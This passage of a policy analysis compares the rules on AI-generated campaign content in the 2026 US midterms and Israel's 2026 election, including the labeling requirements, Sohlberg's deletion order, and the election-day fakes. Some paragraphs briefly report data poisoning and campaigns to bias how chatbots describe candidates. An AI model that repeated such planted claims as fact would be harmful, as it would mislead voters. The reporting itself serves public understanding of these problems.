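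Others in the industry want more uniform disclosure. In October, *The AI Election Ad Surge* (Greenwood, 2026) called for a common transparency baseline, noting that campaigns were producing more versions of their ads, for more screens, at unprecedented speed. A consultant who runs one ad in ten states now has to check ten sets of rules on wording, type size and dates. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the AI tool.

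Some candidates advertised that they had not used AI. Talarico, for example, ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI." Ridout thinks Democrats face more risk to their reputations if they use a tool they want to regulate. That risk would not restrain Republican sponsors, who ran more than 80 percent of the known AI-generated ads. A voluntary pledge would therefore mostly affect the campaigns that already have a reason to avoid such ads.

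### Before the 2028 campaign

House Democrats said in August that they would push legislation on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power, according to Axios. They now have the majority to pass a bill in the House. The consultants' proposal could be a starting point for a compromise, since both sides accept labels on deceptive content. They would still have to settle whether the federal law replaces stricter state laws. Bans like Minnesota's would be the hardest to reconcile with a federal label rule.

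Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, doubts that labels alone will fix much. "The problem isn't AI," he told the Times. "The problem is deception." A cheap actor or a misleading edit can deceive voters too. One option is a narrow ban on lies about when, where and how to vote, whatever technology produced them. Mendez said such a limit was one way to make California's law easier to defend. The ban would cover a fake call telling people that the election is on Wednesday, but not an ad featuring a fake Talarico.

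States that want broader rules in place for 2028 need to leave time for lawsuits. Kohls sued within minutes after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California laws on September 17, 2024. Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 fifteen days later, during the presidential campaign, but didn't issue a final ruling until August 2025. On that schedule, a trial court could issue a final ruling on a law signed in early 2027 before the first presidential primaries, but probably not on one signed that fall.

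## Assessments from Israel and other countries

Israel elected a new parliament, the Knesset, on October 27, 2026, a week before the American midterms. *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026), a Channel 4 News report from Britain, said on the day of the vote that people were already calling it that. "World's first" is hard to defend, because Hungary had voted in April, and *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes the governing party Fidesz's heavy use of AI-generated content as a turning point in campaign strategy.

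Israel is a good comparison for the United States because politicians in both countries had much the same tools at the same time under very different laws, but hardly anyone seems to have compared the two votes since. Einhorn's *The First AI Election Is Over* (2026), published in the business daily Globes, examined what Israelis had learned from their campaign, but it appeared on November 2, before Americans had voted. *Elections in the AI Era*, a collection of the Israel Democracy Institute's work on the subject, contained no post-election assessment as of November 20. Whitman (2026) analyzed the midterms in Globes two days after the vote, but the article is about whether Israel had decided them as an issue. The experts Whitman interviewed doubted it because they thought nobody votes on foreign policy.

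Most Israeli advice about AI and elections dates from before both the Israeli election and the US midterms. Some of it consisted of forecasts, which could then be checked against the Israeli campaign.

### What the Israeli rules require

Israel's Central Elections Committee, chaired by a Supreme Court justice, supervises national elections. According to Ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*, the Knesset member Eitan Ginzburg asked the chair, Deputy Chief Justice Noam Sohlberg, for protective measures before the campaign. Sohlberg issued temporary rules that apply to campaign material first published on or after July 26.

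The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES* reports that publishers must label created or altered material showing a person, place, event, document or object if viewers could mistake it for authentic documentation. On an image, the label must be prominent and readable. In a video, it must stay on screen for as long as the altered content does. An audio recording needs a spoken notice at the beginning and end. Omitting the label may be illegal.

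Kennedy wrote that the committee had ordered labels on all AI-generated posts, which overstates the rule. One AI-generated video on Benjamin Netanyahu's X account shows the opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot carrying a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, who leads the Arab party Ra'am. Nobody would mistake it for real footage, so it probably needs no label.

The Israeli rule is also usefully broader than Oregon's law on fake depictions of real individuals. It covers places and events too, so it could apply to an ad that uses AI to enlarge a crowd.

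In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (El País, 2026), Dale Leal reports that the AI notice in Ken Paxton's Texas ad about James Talarico and the Bible appeared at the 20-second mark. A notice that late would break Israel's timing rule if the ad required one, which it might not because the scene is so absurd. Dale Leal adds that the ad places remarks Talarico really made in an invented setting, so it resembles the hard case of a true quotation in a synthetic voice.

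### The ruling against Smotrich

Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich had posted a realistic AI-generated video on Facebook. In it, a figure resembling Eisenkot shakes hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the chairman of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas joins them. The video was captioned as edited with AI. On the day the labeling rules took effect, Sohlberg ordered Smotrich and his party to delete it from every platform they controlled (Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026)).

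Sohlberg said the video violated an existing ban on unfair interference in election propaganda because it showed meetings and political ties that didn't exist. He said the caption didn't remedy the violation because users won't reliably notice a label, given how Facebook displays posts.

A campaign in Israel must therefore label a realistic fake, and may still have to delete it. Under Hawaii's law, by contrast, a prominent disclaimer made a deceptive ad legal. Sohlberg's doubt about labels is consistent with the American evidence that many viewers miss them. The committee told Kennedy that even labeled fakes can leave a lasting impression on voters.

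### How enforcement worked

The committee acted against both the government's side and the opposition. *No Budget for an Election Campaign?* (Einhorn, 2026) reported that by the end of August, two videos suspected of using AI had been brought to the committee and taken down. A month later, *The Answer to the Electoral Threshold* (Einhorn, 2026) reported that the opposition politicians Yair Lapid and Yair Golan had also had to take down posts.

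That is quick by American standards. Oregon officials were still investigating Jonathan Lockwood's ads in August, three months after he had lost his primary.

But the known removals are a handful, and politicians posted AI content by the thousand. Researchers at Israel's Open University, led by Anat Ben David, monitored the accounts of parties and candidates (Weisberg (2026) described the project in Globes). Kennedy reports that they analyzed more than 50,000 posts and found AI-generated content in almost 15 percent, or roughly 7,500. Just under a third of the posts from Netanyahu's party, Likud, contained it, as did more than a quarter of his own. (Kennedy calls all of this content "deepfakes," which is probably too strong, because the project looks for any use of AI.)

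Many of those posts would not have needed a label. Nobody seems to have published the share that needed one but lacked it, so it is impossible to say how well parties complied.

The committee also has to rule on everything else in a campaign. In August, the Walla commentary *The Message Is Allowed, the Pixel Is Forbidden* (2026) complained that the committee should have been dealing with deepfakes and bots, but was spending hours on whether a cannon visible in the background for a few seconds was a forbidden use of army property.

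### Two forecasts from July

The Knesset's research center published a study before the campaign. Kahan's *The Knesset Warns* (2026), published on the news site Ynet, summarized the study as finding that Israel wasn't ready. The researchers, Roy Goldschmidt and Yael Levi Ariel, warned that an open language model was now enough to create thousands of fake accounts that argue in fluent Hebrew. They also described data poisoning, in which people plant false claims online so that chatbots will repeat them as fact. Kahan wrote that Israel was using a propaganda law from 1959 to fight these threats.

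Four days later, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI* called the labeling rules welcome but "only a beginning." It followed a Likud video in which an AI-generated Eisenkot turns away from a figure that critics thought resembled his son, who was killed in Gaza in 2023. Likud denied intending any resemblance and replaced the figure. The editorial called for a fast complaints process, substantial penalties, party responsibility for content that others spread on a party's behalf, and prompt action by platforms against realistic fakes, but said satire should be left alone.

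| Forecast | What happened | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| AI would make it cheap to run fake accounts in good Hebrew | The watchdog group FakeReporter found a network of more than 100 fictitious Instagram profiles, some with AI-generated photos | Right about the method, though the network was far smaller than "thousands" |
| Labeling rules wouldn't stop fakes from spreading | An AI-generated image drew over two million views on election day | Right |
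| Campaigns might benefit from fakes that come from supposedly independent sources | Netanyahu shared that image with a television channel's report | Right |
| Rulings might come too late to matter | Several posts came down weeks before the vote | Too gloomy about the campaign, but right about election day |
| Removing a post might be too weak a penalty | Two opposition politicians, Lapid and Golan, still had to remove posts in September | Plausible, but nobody knows what they would have posted under heavier penalties |

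### Election day

FakeReporter studied the false claims that circulated on October 27, and Kahan (2026) reported its findings the next day in *Queues That Never Were*. Together the claims drew more than three million views, over two million of them on a single post.

In that post, Netanyahu shared a report from Channel 14, a right-wing television channel, about unusually large crowds at polling stations in Arab towns. The accompanying picture appeared to show masses of voters in the town of Sakhnin. FakeReporter concluded that the picture was entirely AI-generated. Media figures and members of the governing coalition shared it.

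The labeling rule covers places and events, so it was written for pictures like this one. But it applies to campaign material, and it is unclear whether a picture attached to a news report counts before a candidate shares it. Even an immediate ruling would have had little time to limit the effect, because a post meant to get people to the polls that day has its effect within hours.

Several of the other falsehoods did not depend on AI. An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers claimed that senior Ra'am officials had brought a truck carrying eight million shekels in cash to hand out to voters. An X account revived an old lie that the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze community had told its members to vote for Likud. Netanyahu shared a claim that someone was spoiling ballot slips for right-wing parties, with a photo of a crumpled slip. The elections committee quickly replied that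 it had found no evidence of systematic spoiling. Netanyahu had also warned about Arab turnout on election day in 2015, without an AI-generated image. A ban on AI fakes would have removed the most-viewed picture from October 27, but not most of the other falsehoods on the list.

### Did any of it change votes?

The Israeli evidence goes no further than the American evidence. Of Blizovsky's four steps, it gets only as far as distribution. Blizovsky cites a deepfake of the television commentator Ehud Yaari praising Netanyahu, which had more than 250,000 views and which many commenters took for real. This is stronger evidence of deception than anything known about the Paxton ad, but it doesn't show that anyone voted differently.

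Ifigenia Moutzi, who researches online disinformation, analyzed Israeli election posts from the start of October for Channel 4 and found that AI-generated posts got nearly three times as many likes as others. Part of the difference may come from who posts them. Suppose that popular accounts publish a tenth of all posts, get ten times as many likes per post as everyone else, and use AI in 30 percent of their posts, compared with 10 percent for other accounts. AI posts would then average 1.9 times as many likes as ordinary ones, even if using AI had no effect on likes. These numbers are invented, but Netanyahu has a huge audience and uses AI more than most. Comparing each account's AI posts with its own ordinary posts would remove this problem. Einhorn's retrospective is consistent with this explanation, since the parties that posted most didn't always get the most attention.

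Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications professor at Reichman University, told Kennedy that after elections shaped by opaque algorithms, "we can never be sure anymore" that they were fine. Haleva-Amir is right that nobody can reconstruct what moved each voter, but that has always been hard, and experiments can still measure the average effect of a given kind of content. Also, if nobody can ever know whether AI distorted a result, every losing side can say that it did. In the days around the vote, government supporters, including Netanyahu's son Yair, were already citing supposedly "illogical" turnout in Arab towns as a sign of fraud, a claim FakeReporter called unfounded.

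### A quarter of Israelis and their chatbots

Kennedy also cites a survey in which a quarter of Israelis were considering or intending to use AI chatbots to decide how to vote. The polling company Geocartography conducted it for the Israel Internet Association, and The Jerusalem Post gives the sample as 1,005 people. The question was broader than Kennedy's summary, since the news agency JNS and CTech's *AI Enters the Israeli Election* report that it asked about AI "or another online service," which could include an ordinary online quiz that matches voters with parties.

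The Israeli survey asked what people might do, so its result is not directly comparable with Pew's much lower figure of 8 percent for Americans who said they were using chatbots for election information. A fairer comparison comes from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which found that one in five US voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Some of the remaining gap could reflect how common chatbots are in Israel. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* put ChatGPT's reach there in 2026 at 88 percent of the public and 90 percent of people aged 18 to 34.

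In Britain, researchers estimated that 13 percent of voters had used chatbots around the 2024 election for information relevant to their choice. Blizovsky, who cites the estimate, says it came from a representative survey of 2,499 eligible voters. The estimate measures actual use, so it is more comparable to the results of Pew's question than to those of the Israeli one.

Two days before the Israeli vote, Kahan (2026), in *Just Before the Ballot Box*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same set of political positions and asked each whom to vote for. Their recommendations differed. Kahan attributes this to how each chatbot interprets the answers and concludes that none of them is really objective. A small journalistic test can't show how often this happens. Chatbots can also disagree more easily in Israel than in the US, because several Israeli parties hold similar positions and a voter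 may reasonably weigh them in more than one way, while a chatbot asked about Talarico and Paxton has only two serious options. The test still gives voters a good reason to ask chatbots what the parties propose and then make the choice themselves.

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who heads the Israel Democracy Institute's program on democracy in the digital age, warned in the Times of Israel before the election that a race was under way to "poison, bias, or exploit" chatbots. A milder version of that race exists in the United States. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. A conservative center, whose director told The Atlantic "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," studies which sources the models cite.

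### What Israeli institutions want

After Likud's accounts posted a fabricated image of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, the Israel Democracy Institute went beyond labeling and called for urgent steps to prohibit the use of such material against political opponents. It has also argued that the transparency rules for election polls should extend to prediction markets and to "synthetic simulations," forecasts that are not based on asking voters. The second proposal would also suit the US, given the interest in replacing survey respondents with language models, and it would burden speech much less than a ban.

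The Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv is more concerned with foreign governments. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns*, David Siman-Tov, a senior researcher there, faults the state for protecting infrastructure instead of the "cognitive space" in which citizens form opinions. That goal is vague, and a government that took it literally could end up policing opinions, but the problem behind it is clear. The state comptroller reported in June that Israel had no national policy on foreign influence operations and no authority responsible for them, and nearly one in five identified campaigns had planted material that Israeli media then reported as genuine. FakeReporter again suspected an Iranian network on election day, and a labeling rule for Israeli parties does not address foreign campaigns.

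### The midterms seen from abroad

Foreign newspapers and agencies published many articles on AI in the midterms in the two weeks before the vote. These articles predate the result, so they show what outsiders expected.

State and state-aligned media have reason to dwell on the ugliest ads, because each one makes American democracy look worse. *Shame and Falsehood* (Makushnikova, 2026), published in the pro-Kremlin daily Izvestia on October 21, presented deepfakes as a new weapon for Republicans. The false accusation against Talarico that the Council on Foreign Relations links to Russia had appeared online the day before.

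The Chinese state news agency Xinhua drew mostly on American sources for *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The article opens with AI-driven disinformation "flooding voters' feeds" and supports this with the Wesleyan group's October count, which includes harmless ads and so doesn't measure disinformation. It also leaves out total ad spending. An article in El País gives nearly the same count but the opposite impression of its size. In it, Dale Leal calls the money spent on AI ads "a drop in the bucket" beside total ad spending of more than $10 billion, and says the electoral effect is yet to be seen.

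Xinhua's report for Chinese readers is more measured. *US Midterm Elections* (Huang, 2026) mentions AI's low place in Pew's ranking of issues. It also cites a finding from the consultants' foundation that nearly four in ten US voters had received election information through AI search summaries, several times the share who told Pew they were using chatbots for election information. Only about half of the voters who had received the summaries knew that AI had written them. Neither Xinhua article mentions influence operations by foreign governments, including China.

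Other outlets were already asking the question that Wright later answered too confidently. Al Bayan, a daily owned by the government of Dubai, asked in *AI Videos Ignite the American Elections* (2026) whether the videos would turn against their makers. The South African broadcaster eNCA ran an article from the French agency AFP under the headline *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), which claimed an effect eight days before vote counting began.

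### Which lessons transfer

| | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | One national committee, whose chair can order a post deleted during the campaign | Differing state laws, no federal labeling rule, and courts that apply strict scrutiny |
| What researchers counted | Posts by politicians and parties: AI content in almost 15% of more than 50,000 | Paid ads: 289 with AI content, costing $187 million |
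| Heaviest known users | Likud, including Netanyahu | Republican candidates and their allies |
| Suspected foreign source | Iran | Russia |
| Evidence of effect on votes | None beyond views, likes and comments | None beyond spending, views and election results |

The two counts can't show which country's politicians used more AI, because one covers mostly free posts and the other covers paid advertising. In both counts, as in Hungary, the party in power was the heaviest known user. Because there are only three cases and all three parties are on the right, it is impossible to tell whether holding office had anything to do with it.

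Sohlberg's deletion order is the part of the Israeli system least likely to work in the United States. Judges have struck down milder laws, so a state official who ordered a candidate to delete a labeled political video would almost certainly lose in court. The United States also has no body with the committee's national reach. States could still copy the committee's speed by setting short deadlines for ruling on complaints about missing labels.

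The wording of the Israeli rule would be easier to adopt elsewhere. It applies to content that viewers could mistake for authentic documentation, so it does not cover caricatures but does cover realistic depictions of crowds and places. It requires a readable notice for as long as the altered content is on screen, which is much less demanding than Hawaii's requirement. A state that adopted it would have a better chance of defending it in court, although no American court has ruled on a label that modest.

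Monitoring needs no new law. The Open University team tracked what politicians posted on their own accounts, which the Wesleyan count leaves out. An American university could do the same for congressional candidates in 2028 and record whether each realistic fake carried a label, which would provide the missing compliance rate.
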